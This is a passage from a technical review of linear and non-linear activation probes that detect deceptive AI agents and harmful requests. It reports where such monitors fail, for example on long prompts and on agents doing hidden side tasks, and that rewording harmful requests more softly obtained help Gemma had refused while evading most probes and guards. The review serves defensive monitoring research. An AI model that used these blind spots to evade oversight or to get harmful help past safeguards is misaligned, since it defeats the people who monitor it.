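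An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well on Llama's identical denials, with an AUROC of 0.779 at the same layer. Instruction data can therefore produce a direction that carries some information about whether a denial is true, which weakens the case for a second direction separate from the persona direction. Adding the persona and knowledge scores improved AUROC on identical denials by 0.066, but average transfer across Liars' Bench barely changed. The sum of two linear scores is itself a single-direction score, so this experiment doesn't test whether two separate alarms would catch more lies.

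### Recall at strict limits

Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at strict thresholds, and none caught half of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate. On Llama, the best persona direction caught 47%, and adding the knowledge direction to it reduced that to 38%.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a steeper fall for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The agents did everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as an authority's order or a broken tool. An automated auditor compared each agent's report with what the agent had done. The researchers then trained a single-direction probe to detect false claims and used the highest token score in each task as the task's score.

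The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all 37 deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 5% of neutral turns, but only 21 (57%) at 2% and 7 (19%) at 1%. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per turn is high for long tasks. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of average length (16 turns) would trigger at least one about 15% of the time.

It is unclear from these numbers what the missed runs lacked. With so few deceptive runs, the recall at 1% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced. It could therefore detect only what GLM inferred from the text, not any signs of deception that were present only inside Gemini.

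### Broader data and more expressive probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a large and varied training set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. A reply is labelled deceptive when it states something the model believes to be false. In about three quarters of the conversations, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and replies "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be true or false, depending on the first answer. If all four combinations of answer and reply are equally common, a probe that recognises only a deceptive first answer, or only the word "No", does no better than chance at identifying deceptive replies.

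Researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden side task. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest models also caught more side-task steps than the monitors it was compared with.

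The researchers had instructed the agents to carry out the side tasks, so a probe could have detected the instruction instead of the deception. The test partly controls for this by counting the steps before an agent began its side task as honest. The hidden instruction was already present in those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them too. In another test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Results for other hidden goals were less consistent, with one AUROC as low as 0.63.

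Four kinds of probe were trained on the same data, which helps to separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the data. The simplest averages six linear probes, each on a different layer at one token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two combine information across many tokens and layers, one of them using attention. On the larger models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94 and the other two 0.98. For the three largest models, the probes kept improving with more data, up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples.

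For most of the larger models, the more expressive probe adds little once the training data are broad. Kimi K3 provides the best evidence here that linear probes miss something. The small networks use the same tokens and layers as the linear probes, so their gain of 0.05 suggests that the same activations contain non-linear information. The further gain to 0.98 could come from other tokens or from combining layers. But even the simplest probe uses six directions, one per layer, so its success doesn't show that one direction is enough.

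Al Zami and colleagues test the effect of training data more cleanly, because they kept the probe to one direction at one layer of Llama. When trained on one of six datasets, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the other five. When trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, it averaged 0.850, or 0.915 without the denied-knowledge dataset. Training on more varied lies therefore improved detection of an unfamiliar kind of lie without adding directions.

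Poor training contrasts explain most of the failures in these studies, since the same kind of probe does much better when its training examples vary in style, setting or type of lie. Directions the probe doesn't capture remain a plausible cause of the rest, such as the lies about knowledge that probes still ranked poorly after broader training, but none of these experiments tests that cause separately. Deception without false statements is harder to assess. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading but true statements, so their results don't show that broader data would help a probe detect when an agent leaves out what went wrong.

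## Evidence at other tokens and layers

A probe with a good direction can still miss a harmful request if it uses the activation at the wrong token. The model is trained to predict the next token, so the last token's activation in a long prompt may hold little trace of an earlier request. Scoring other tokens with the same direction can then catch the request. The best evidence for this comes from Google's tests on very long prompts. In most other studies of tokens and layers, the researchers also trained new directions, so the gains don't come from position alone.

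### Pooling rules

Let sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b be the score at token j of a prompt with n tokens. Four common rules turn these scores into one:

- Last token: s = sₙ
- Mean: s = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n
- Maximum: s = max(s₁, …, sₙ)
- Attention: s = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·hₙ))

In attention pooling, training sets both w and the vector q, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. The mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation, so a linear probe with mean pooling is still a single-direction probe. Max pooling here applies to the scores, unlike Llorente-Saguer's, which applied to the activations.

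Suppose ordinary tokens have independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution, and a harmful prompt of 1,000 tokens contains one token whose score averages 6. That token raises the prompt's mean score by only 0.006, while the mean scores of benign prompts have a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. At a 1% false-positive rate, mean pooling therefore catches about 2% of these harmful prompts. Maximum pooling, with a threshold of 4.26, catches 96% at the same false-positive rate.

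The maximum needs this high threshold because every token is another chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of individual tokens, but it would flag nearly every benign prompt of 1,000 tokens. If prompts were a million tokens long, even a threshold of 4.26 would flag nearly every benign one. Raising it to 5.61 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but recall falls to 65%.

Attention pooling can fail on long prompts in the opposite way, by giving the harmful token too little weight. Suppose q·h is 7 higher at the harmful token than at the others. Among 1,000 tokens, the harmful token gets 52% of the total weight, and the pooled score is about 3.1. Among a million, it gets 0.1%, and the pooled score is about 0.007.

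### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The single-turn attacks in their training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. For the long-context tests, they placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

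Their simplest probe was linear with mean pooling. A variant kept the same training but, when scoring new prompts, replaced the mean with the maximum of a moving average:

eⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5eⱼ₋₁, with e₀ = 0

After a run of zeros, one token with a score of 6 raises this average to 3, and four such tokens in a row raise it to 5.6. The rule therefore responds more strongly to short runs of high scores than to isolated high scores.

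The mean-pooled probe missed 99.1% of the long-context attacks, and the moving-average version missed 1.7%. Both flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts, so a looser threshold on short traffic doesn't explain the difference. A single direction could detect nearly all of these attacks, but averaging over the whole prompt hid the evidence. The two probes' directions may differ, because the researchers chose the best of 100 training runs for each design. However, neither probe was trained on long prompts.

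The moving average also raised more false alarms, flagging 13.6% of benign long prompts, up from 0.5%, and 75% of benign multi-turn conversations about security, up from 8%. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried more complex designs. The last column of the table gives their weighted test error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
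|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.53% |

MultiMax takes the highest token score from each of several learned scoring vectors and adds them up. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. The AlphaEvolve probe was designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The system tried about 2,500 designs. The attention, MultiMax and rolling probes first pass each activation through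 a small neural network, so their results don't isolate the effect of position on a single direction.

The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and flagged no benign long prompts, as expected if the extra tokens dilute its weights. The paper describes the problem as too many alarms on long prompts, but these error rates show too few. Training the same probe design on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Rolling attention came close to that miss rate when trained only on short prompts, because each token's weight depends only on the other tokens in its window.

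Even with better pooling, the rolling attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the prompts in an automated red-teaming set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probe used, missed 14% and 21% when asked to classify the prompts. It therefore correctly classified at least some of the prompts that the probe missed. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so a shortage of examples could explain many of the multi-turn misses. Kramár and colleagues reduced the overall error further by sending uncertain cases to a language model.

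### Requests missed at the last token

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) looked for evidence at earlier tokens in prompts that a last-token probe had missed. The probe reduced the activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, so it could draw on more than one direction. Doda trained it on plainly worded harmful requests and benign ones, then tested it on 900 prompts that embedded harmful requests in other text. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe detected about 95% of plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the embedded ones.

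Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt for 279 of the 696 misses. In all of them, the unchanged probe scored at least one token of the request above its threshold. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

A high score somewhere in a missed request is almost no evidence of harm, and doesn't show that the probe would have worked at another position, because benign prompts had equally high scores. In XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, every prompt had at least one token above the threshold, and the prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998 on Llama. The probe was also trained only on last tokens, and Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that the best direction depends on the tokens used.

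Doda then trained a sequence model, which uses the order of the tokens as well as their activations. The first step reduced every token's activation to its 64 main principal components. Doda then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. Each treats a token's activation as a draw from one of two Gaussian clouds, with fixed probabilities of staying in the same cloud or switching at the next token. For a message of T tokens, the score is

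s = (log p_harmful − log p_benign)/T

where each p is the probability density that one of the models gives to the whole sequence. Doda set the threshold on the training prompts alone. The table shows the results.

| Model | Misses recovered | XSTest prompts flagged by last-token probe | XSTest prompts flagged by sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
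| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model recovered most misses while raising fewer false alarms, so a looser threshold can't explain the improvement. But it used new directions as well as more tokens. The old probe's 64 dimensions contained only 2% to 4% of the squared length of the average difference between missed prompts and benign training prompts, while the sequence model's 64 dimensions contained 12% to 34%. The sequence model's Gaussian distributions can also detect differences in spread that a linear probe misses. Fitting the same kind of sequence model to the original probe's scores would show how much of the recovery came from using more tokens.

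Widening the last-token probe from 64 to 1,024 dimensions did not reliably improve detection of embedded requests. Detection rose from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3. These probes were trained on plain requests, so a last-token probe trained on embedded requests might do better.

### Scoring longer segments

With maximum pooling, a single technical word can also trigger an alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in conversations about chemistry and biology, where experts and people seeking weapons use many of the same terms. The paper's probe scores each token, averages the scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens, and then averages the eight highest windows. Training also penalises uneven window scores in benign conversations.

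They compared this probe with one trained to give most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows. Their main measure was a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives strict thresholds more weight. On the chemical tests, the second probe raised this score from 78.9% to 81.7% for Llama, from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen and from 76.4% to 78.1% for Gemma. The Llama gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the score rose for all three models.

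He and colleagues attribute the gain to requiring high scores in several windows before raising an alarm. But the windows overlap, so one token can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. If one token scores 160 and its neighbours score 0, each of the 16 windows containing it averages 10, so the eight highest do too. The penalty on uneven scores discourages such spikes more directly. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms, because their scores can stay high over many windows.

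### Attention, MLP and residual-stream activations

In the same study, He and colleagues tested which activations make the best probe input. Each layer of a transformer adds two updates to the residual stream, one from attention and one from an MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. They trained probes on the residual stream, the attention updates, or the MLP updates, joining the activations from all layers into one long vector.

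On the chemical tests, MLP activations beat the residual stream by 12 points for Llama, 6.6 for Qwen and 10.9 for Gemma, again on the logarithmic AUROC. On the biological tests, attention activations were best for Llama and Gemma, and MLP activations for Qwen, with gains over the residual stream of 1.5 to 3.6 points.

These probes needed new directions, because a vector fitted to the residual stream has no fixed meaning for MLP outputs. But the residual stream may also have contained the information. A linear probe on all layers can learn to subtract the residual stream before a layer from the residual stream after it. This gives the sum of the attention and MLP updates, but the probe can't recover each update separately. The gain may come from the information lost in the sum, or the separate updates may be easier to train on.

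### Combining evidence across layers

Sim and Park kept the probe at the last token and combined evidence from every layer. At each layer, they measured whether the activation was closer to the safe or unsafe class mean, whether its nearest neighbours were safe or unsafe, and which side of a trained linear boundary it was on. They used 39 numbers to summarise how these measurements varied across layers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers.

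Combining evidence from different layers raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 34% for the best single layer to 41%, averaged over nine models. On the three hardest benchmarks, which include prompts from real users and human labels, recall rose only from 20.0% to 20.6%, well within the variation between runs. At a 5% false-positive rate on the same benchmarks, however, it rose by 4.9 percentage points.

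The combination helped more when Sim and Park left a benchmark out of the training data, raising average AUROC on the omitted benchmarks from 0.842 to 0.898. But a simpler method, combining difference-of-means scores from all layers, reached 0.889. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the simpler method scored 0.877, compared with 0.798 for the full combination.

They also tested which of the 39 numbers mattered. The numbers describing how far and how consistently a prompt lay on the unsafe side had an AUROC of 0.954 alone, against 0.955 for all 39. Those describing movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next had an AUROC of 0.900 and added almost nothing to the rest. The gain comes mainly from combining similar measurements across layers, which could partly cancel errors in the individual boundaries. Each layer had its own boundary, so these results don't show that the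 best single-layer direction would have caught the prompts it missed if it had been applied at another layer.

### Adding an instruction before the probe

A monitor can also add tokens to the input and probe the activations there. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction after the user's message, such as an instruction to label the input malicious or benign. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the computation for the added tokens, so the instruction does not affect the model's reply.

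The experiments covered three models and nine datasets with malicious prompts, each time leaving the test dataset out of training. Asking for a malicious-or-benign label improved AUROC in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. The table shows average changes in percentage points compared with no added text. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Added instruction | Llama AUROC / recall | Qwen AUROC / recall | Gemma AUROC / recall |
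|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
| Label the input A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Label the input malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B improved AUROC about as much as the real ones, so asking the model to classify seems to matter more for ranking than the category names. At the strict threshold, however, the real labels did much better on Llama. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of that advantage because recall at a single strict threshold is noisy.

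Because the instruction is the same for every prompt, any difference between harmful and benign prompts at its last token must come from the user's message. But the model does further computation on the added tokens, which can make information from the message easier for a linear probe to detect. On Gemma without an instruction, the difference-of-means directions for different malicious datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a classification instruction, the similarity rose to 0.90. A direction computed from all but one of the malicious datasets separated the remaining one from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.74 without the instruction.

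The improvement therefore required both a changed representation and a newly trained direction. On Llama, pooling over the message's own tokens achieved more than half of the same gain without any instruction. The single-token probe averaged an AUROC of 0.898 without an instruction and 0.936 with the malicious-or-benign instruction, while probes that pooled over all tokens reached 0.920 to 0.934 without one.

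## Misses that extra directions do not repair

Many misses may have causes that a second direction would not fix. When a request uses mild wording, the evidence of harm may be weak in every direction. Harmless features such as blunt phrasing may also shift the score as much as harm does. Experiments that reword requests, or pair them with harmless requests on the same topic, give good evidence that harmless features distort the score. In these experiments, better training examples helped a lot, but more flexible probes trained on the same data helped little.

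### The same request in softer words

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. For a request for help stealing from an elderly woman, the indirect version might be a question about how a character in a story could take advantage of a neighbour. The direct version names the act, and the blunt version is a demand for a plan to rob her.

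Two people reviewed 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels is the most reliable.

Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request. In most of these cases, softer wording obtained the help that the model had refused.

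Karne trained two probes on Gemma's activations for 3,000 labelled prompts. The linear probe used the last token of the request, and the attention probe learned how to weight all the tokens. Karne also tested Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues designed to compare an activation with the average harmful and harmless activations at several layers. The other four monitors were text guards, separate language models that classify a prompt's text. The table covers indirect wording, except in the last column, which counts requests that a monitor missed at every level where Gemma answered. All thresholds flag 1% of benign prompts.

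| Monitor | Recall when Gemma refused | Recall when Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The attention probe had a second learned vector and access to every token, but it missed only 11 fewer requests than the linear probe. Four more probes, which used other tokens and layers, each missed between 264 and 316 requests. Two of the text guards did much better, so the text of these requests contains usable evidence of harm. But the guards are different models with their own training, so their results don't show that Gemma's activations contain the same evidence.

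A looser threshold recovers many of the misses. At a 10% false-positive rate, the linear probe missed 107 of the 344 requests and the attention probe missed 93. Most of the requests therefore scored higher than most benign prompts, but not by enough to pass a strict threshold. The number of misses also depended on which benign prompts were used to set the threshold. When Karne used a different collection of chats to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe missed 326 requests.

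Karne then measured how far requests lay along the harm direction that Latent Guard uses, in standard deviations of the benign scores. The 1% threshold was at 2.1. Blunt requests that Gemma refused averaged 4.9, and indirect requests that it answered averaged 1.2. Scores for the 344 requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer version that Gemma answered. A direction that easily detects a blunt request can therefore miss the same request in softer words.

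### Combining monitors

Several weak scores can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. Suppose harmful requests average 1.2 standard deviations above benign ones on each of two probes with independent errors. At a 1% false-positive rate, one probe catches 13% of harmful requests. At the same overall rate, flagging a request when either score passes its own threshold catches 16%, and setting one threshold on the sum of the scores catches 26%. If the two probes make identical errors, neither combination helps.

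Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, raising an alarm whenever either monitor fired and holding the combined false-positive rate at 1%. No pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The linear and attention probes together missed 276 requests, more than either missed alone, because keeping the combined rate at 1% required a stricter threshold for each. All seven monitors together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent.

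Averaging works better for the probes. Karne ranked each prompt's linear and attention probe scores against the benign prompts, then averaged the two ranks. The average missed 232 requests, compared with 259 for the better probe alone. The two probes therefore capture some complementary information, but their average still missed two thirds of the requests.

### Blunt wording as a harmless feature

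If probes and guards treat bluntness as a sign of harm, adding the effect of blunt wording to a request's activations should raise their scores. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard on indirect requests that Gemma had answered, leaving the text unchanged but shifting the activations toward those for blunt wording by the average difference between the two. The share of requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 26%.

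The same experiment worked almost as well with a shift computed only from harmless prompts. Karne rewrote 450 of these prompts at the three levels of explicitness. Adding their average shift raised the share of requests flagged to 96% and the guard's internal harm score by 3.8 standard deviations. Since the rewritten prompts contained nothing harmful, this is strong evidence that blunt wording by itself increases the harm score. But Karne added the shift only to harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen3Guard would flag harmless requests after the same edit.

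Karne also removed the harm direction from the original shift. The remaining shift barely changed the harm score but still raised the share flagged to 85%, so Qwen3Guard's verdict depends on more than that one direction. The remaining shift may have contained more than explicitness, though. Karne points out that removing one difference-of-means direction cannot rule out harm information elsewhere in the activations.

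A second measurement suggests that such information may matter. At a 1% false-positive rate, the harm direction inside Qwen3Guard caught 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while the guard's own verdict caught 26%. In Llama Guard 3, the direction caught 3% and the verdict 4%. How much a single direction misses can thus vary between guards. The verdict's extra detections in Qwen3Guard could come from other directions in the same activations or from later computation.

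### Retraining a text guard on all three wordings

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to try to stop its verdicts from depending on wording. Karne trained it on 450 of the harmful requests and tested recall on 105 others that Gemma answered in indirect wording. The table shows how much recall depended on the choice of training examples, with thresholds again set at 1% false positives.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
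|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

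When only the harmful examples used indirect wording, the guard began to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings largely removed that problem. The last row shows the opposite failure, where the guard missed harmful prompts. The extra harmless prompts in that row came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of innocent requests that sound dangerous, and many used indirect wording. Karne attributes the failure to the guard learning to treat this style as safe.

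The improvement came with more false alarms on XSTest. Karne reduced them from 9.4% to 4.8% by adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words, written in all three wordings, and by penalising changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. Recall stayed at 88%.

These results show that a guard can learn to detect indirect requests, but not that a probe on Gemma can do the same. Fine-tuning can create a representation that the guard lacked, while a probe can only use what Gemma already computes. Karne did not retrain either probe on the rewritten requests.

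### Probes compared with the model's own refusals

A probe may catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses because it flags more prompts overall. Mishra and colleagues controlled for this by setting each probe's threshold so that the probe flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. They tested 15 models and 38 combinations of method, token and training set on existing requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or otherwise rewritten.

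Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. If a monitor catches a share c₁ of the prompts the model refuses and c₂ of those it answers, its gain in recall over the refusals is

gain = (1 − r)c₂ − r(1 − c₁)

For example, suppose the model refuses 32% of harmful prompts, and a monitor catches 80% of the harmful prompts it refuses and 27% of those it answers. The monitor's recall is 44%, which is 12 percentage points higher than the model's refusal rate. It gains 18.4 points by catching prompts the model answered and loses 6.4 by missing prompts the model refused.

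Mishra and colleagues found the same totals, with 44% recall for activations at the last token before the reply and 32% for the models' refusals. However, they attribute much of the gain to having identified refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. Some replies counted as answers had refused in other words, hedged or left out the harmful part. In those cases, the probe had detected the model's reluctance rather than a harmful request that the model was fully willing to answer.

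To test how closely a score follows refusal, they compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models gave every prompt the same score, the scores would mispredict B's refusals to the same degree that they predicted A's, and Π would be 0. Directly estimating each model's probability of refusing gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49. Scores from the last token before the reply varied with each model's own decisions, while scores from the last token of the request were largely independent of them.

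Despite that independence, the request-token scores were not good detectors. They performed worse on rewritten prompts and caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. A classifier based on word counts ranked harmful prompts better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. Linear probes and small neural networks, which are non-linear probes, did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes from the text), so making the probe non-linear gave no clear advantage over classifying the text directly.

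### False alarms on benign prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained single-direction probes on four base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. Tsatsos then applied the unchanged probes to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each base model. DeepSeek had trained the reasoning models on text generated by its larger R1 model.

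The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from base model to successor, but probes transferred unchanged worked about as well as before. Their AUROC on XSTest was 0.878 to 0.931 in the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 in the successors. New probes trained on the successors beat the transferred ones by only 0.006 to 0.033. This is consistent with part of the rotation being orthogonal to the probe's direction.

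False alarms were a much larger problem. Tsatsos tested the base-model probes on OR-Bench prompts, using logistic regression's default threshold of a 50% probability of harm. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts. The base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test on ordinary traffic would have missed most of the problem.

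These false alarms occurred even though the training set, XSTest, contained harmless prompts with alarming words. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, which neither had trained on. The probes had learned more than a list of alarming words, but much of what they learned did not transfer to harmless prompts written in another style.

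A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Adding directions alone would not fix this, because the operator would still have to set a threshold that works for both sets of prompts.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Matched pairs make it harder for a probe to rely on the topic instead of harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to draft 450 pairs of requests and checked every pair by hand. One request in each pair is for help with a harmful action, and the other is for help with legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. The main test set has 70 pairs.

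Schwarz first trained difference-of-means probes on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions, with maximum pooling over activations. In five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, these probes separated other AdvBench prompts from harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On the 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

Yet the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Both results can be true. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 on one topic, and 3 and 2 on another. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the two classes and the AUROC is 0.75, because the harmless request on the first topic scores higher than the harmful request on the second.

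Schwarz chose the original thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. At those thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. With a new threshold chosen from some pairs and tested on others, the balanced error (the average of the miss and false-positive rates) was still 23% to 33%.

To test whether the shape of the probe caused the misses, Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same activations. The last two can learn curved boundaries. Schwarz also fitted a covariance-adjusted difference of means on a separate collection of 3,008 requests in 43 categories, and tested it on three of the five models.

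| Probe | AUROC on 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.701 to 0.860 | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.799 to 0.893 | 43% to 67% | 1% to 7% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 0.726 to 0.803 | 20% to 57% | 1% to 21% |
| Small neural network | 0.778 to 0.876 | 29% to 53% | 0% to 6% |
| Covariance-adjusted, broader data | 0.945 to 0.974 | 94% to 97% | 16% to 26% |

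Logistic regression had a higher AUROC than either non-linear probe in every model. The training set had only 200 examples from two very different sources, so the non-linear probes' extra flexibility gave them more ways to separate the sources but did not help them learn the distinction that the pairs test.

The covariance-adjusted probe used a single direction and did much better. Schwarz changed the layer, pooling rule and prompt format along with the training data, so we can't attribute the whole gain to broader data. Schwarz also set this method's thresholds after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so its results may be optimistic. On the other three sets of pairs, the probe caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones. A more flexible version that adjusted the covariance separately around each request had a slightly lower AUROC range on the 70 pairs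 (0.943 to 0.964).

### Telling an unread signal from an absent one

When a probe fails on matched pairs, the activations may lack the distinction, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. A researcher can test this by training a stronger probe on some of the pairs and checking whether it separates the others. Both requests in a pair must be in the same set, training or test, because their shared topic would otherwise link a test request to a training request with the opposite label.

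Schwarz ran this test on three models, using the activation at the last token of the user's request. Logistic regression separated held-out pairs with an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995, and the two non-linear classifiers reached 0.980 to 0.994. Without retraining, the logistic regression probes also reached 0.939 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, and one direction was enough to detect it. Since the original probes used pooled activations at other layers, some of the improvement may come from using different activations as well as from the new training labels.

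High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that a probe measures harm, because the two requests in each pair may differ consistently in wording. Text-only classifiers trained on the 70 pairs reached AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.955 on held-out pairs. In a separate analysis, Schwarz found that activation-based predictions added nothing measurable once text-based predictions were available. An automated judge found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of its comparisons. A stricter test would use pairs from independent writers and include a text-only classifier trained on the same examples.

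If a flexible probe separates held-out pairs and a single-direction probe trained on the same data does not, a single linear score is not enough to capture the distinction. If both fail, the signal may be absent or the training set may be too small.

Karne's rewritten requests would suit this test. A researcher could train new probes on Gemma's activations for harmful and harmless prompts in all three wordings, then measure recall on indirect versions of held-out requests at a 1% false-positive rate. If a retrained linear probe detected most of these indirect requests, the 270 misses would largely reflect a poor choice of direction. If it did not, but a probe with several directions did at the same token and layer, that would be much stronger evidence that a single direction was too limited.

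## Probes that read more than one direction

A probe that uses several directions can in principle catch harmful requests that every single-direction probe misses. However, the gains on the largest test of harmful prompts are about one percentage point, and a more flexible probe can do worse than a linear one when there are only a few hundred training examples. The table lists five designs roughly in order of capacity, which is how varied a boundary a probe can draw between harmful and benign activations. The sizes assume activations of 4,096 numbers, which give a single-direction probe 4,097 weights.

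| Design | Score | Weights | Misses it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 linear probes, alarm if any fires | Highest of wₖ·h + bₖ | 66,000 | Types of harm in different directions |
| Subspace probe, 64 directions | ‖Ah‖² + b | 262,000 | Harmful activations that spread more widely |
| Polynomial probe, degree 5 | w·h + b + T₂ + T₃ + T₄ + T₅ | 1.05 million | Harm that depends on combinations of features |
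| Neural network, 64 hidden units | v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b | 262,000 | Irregular boundaries |
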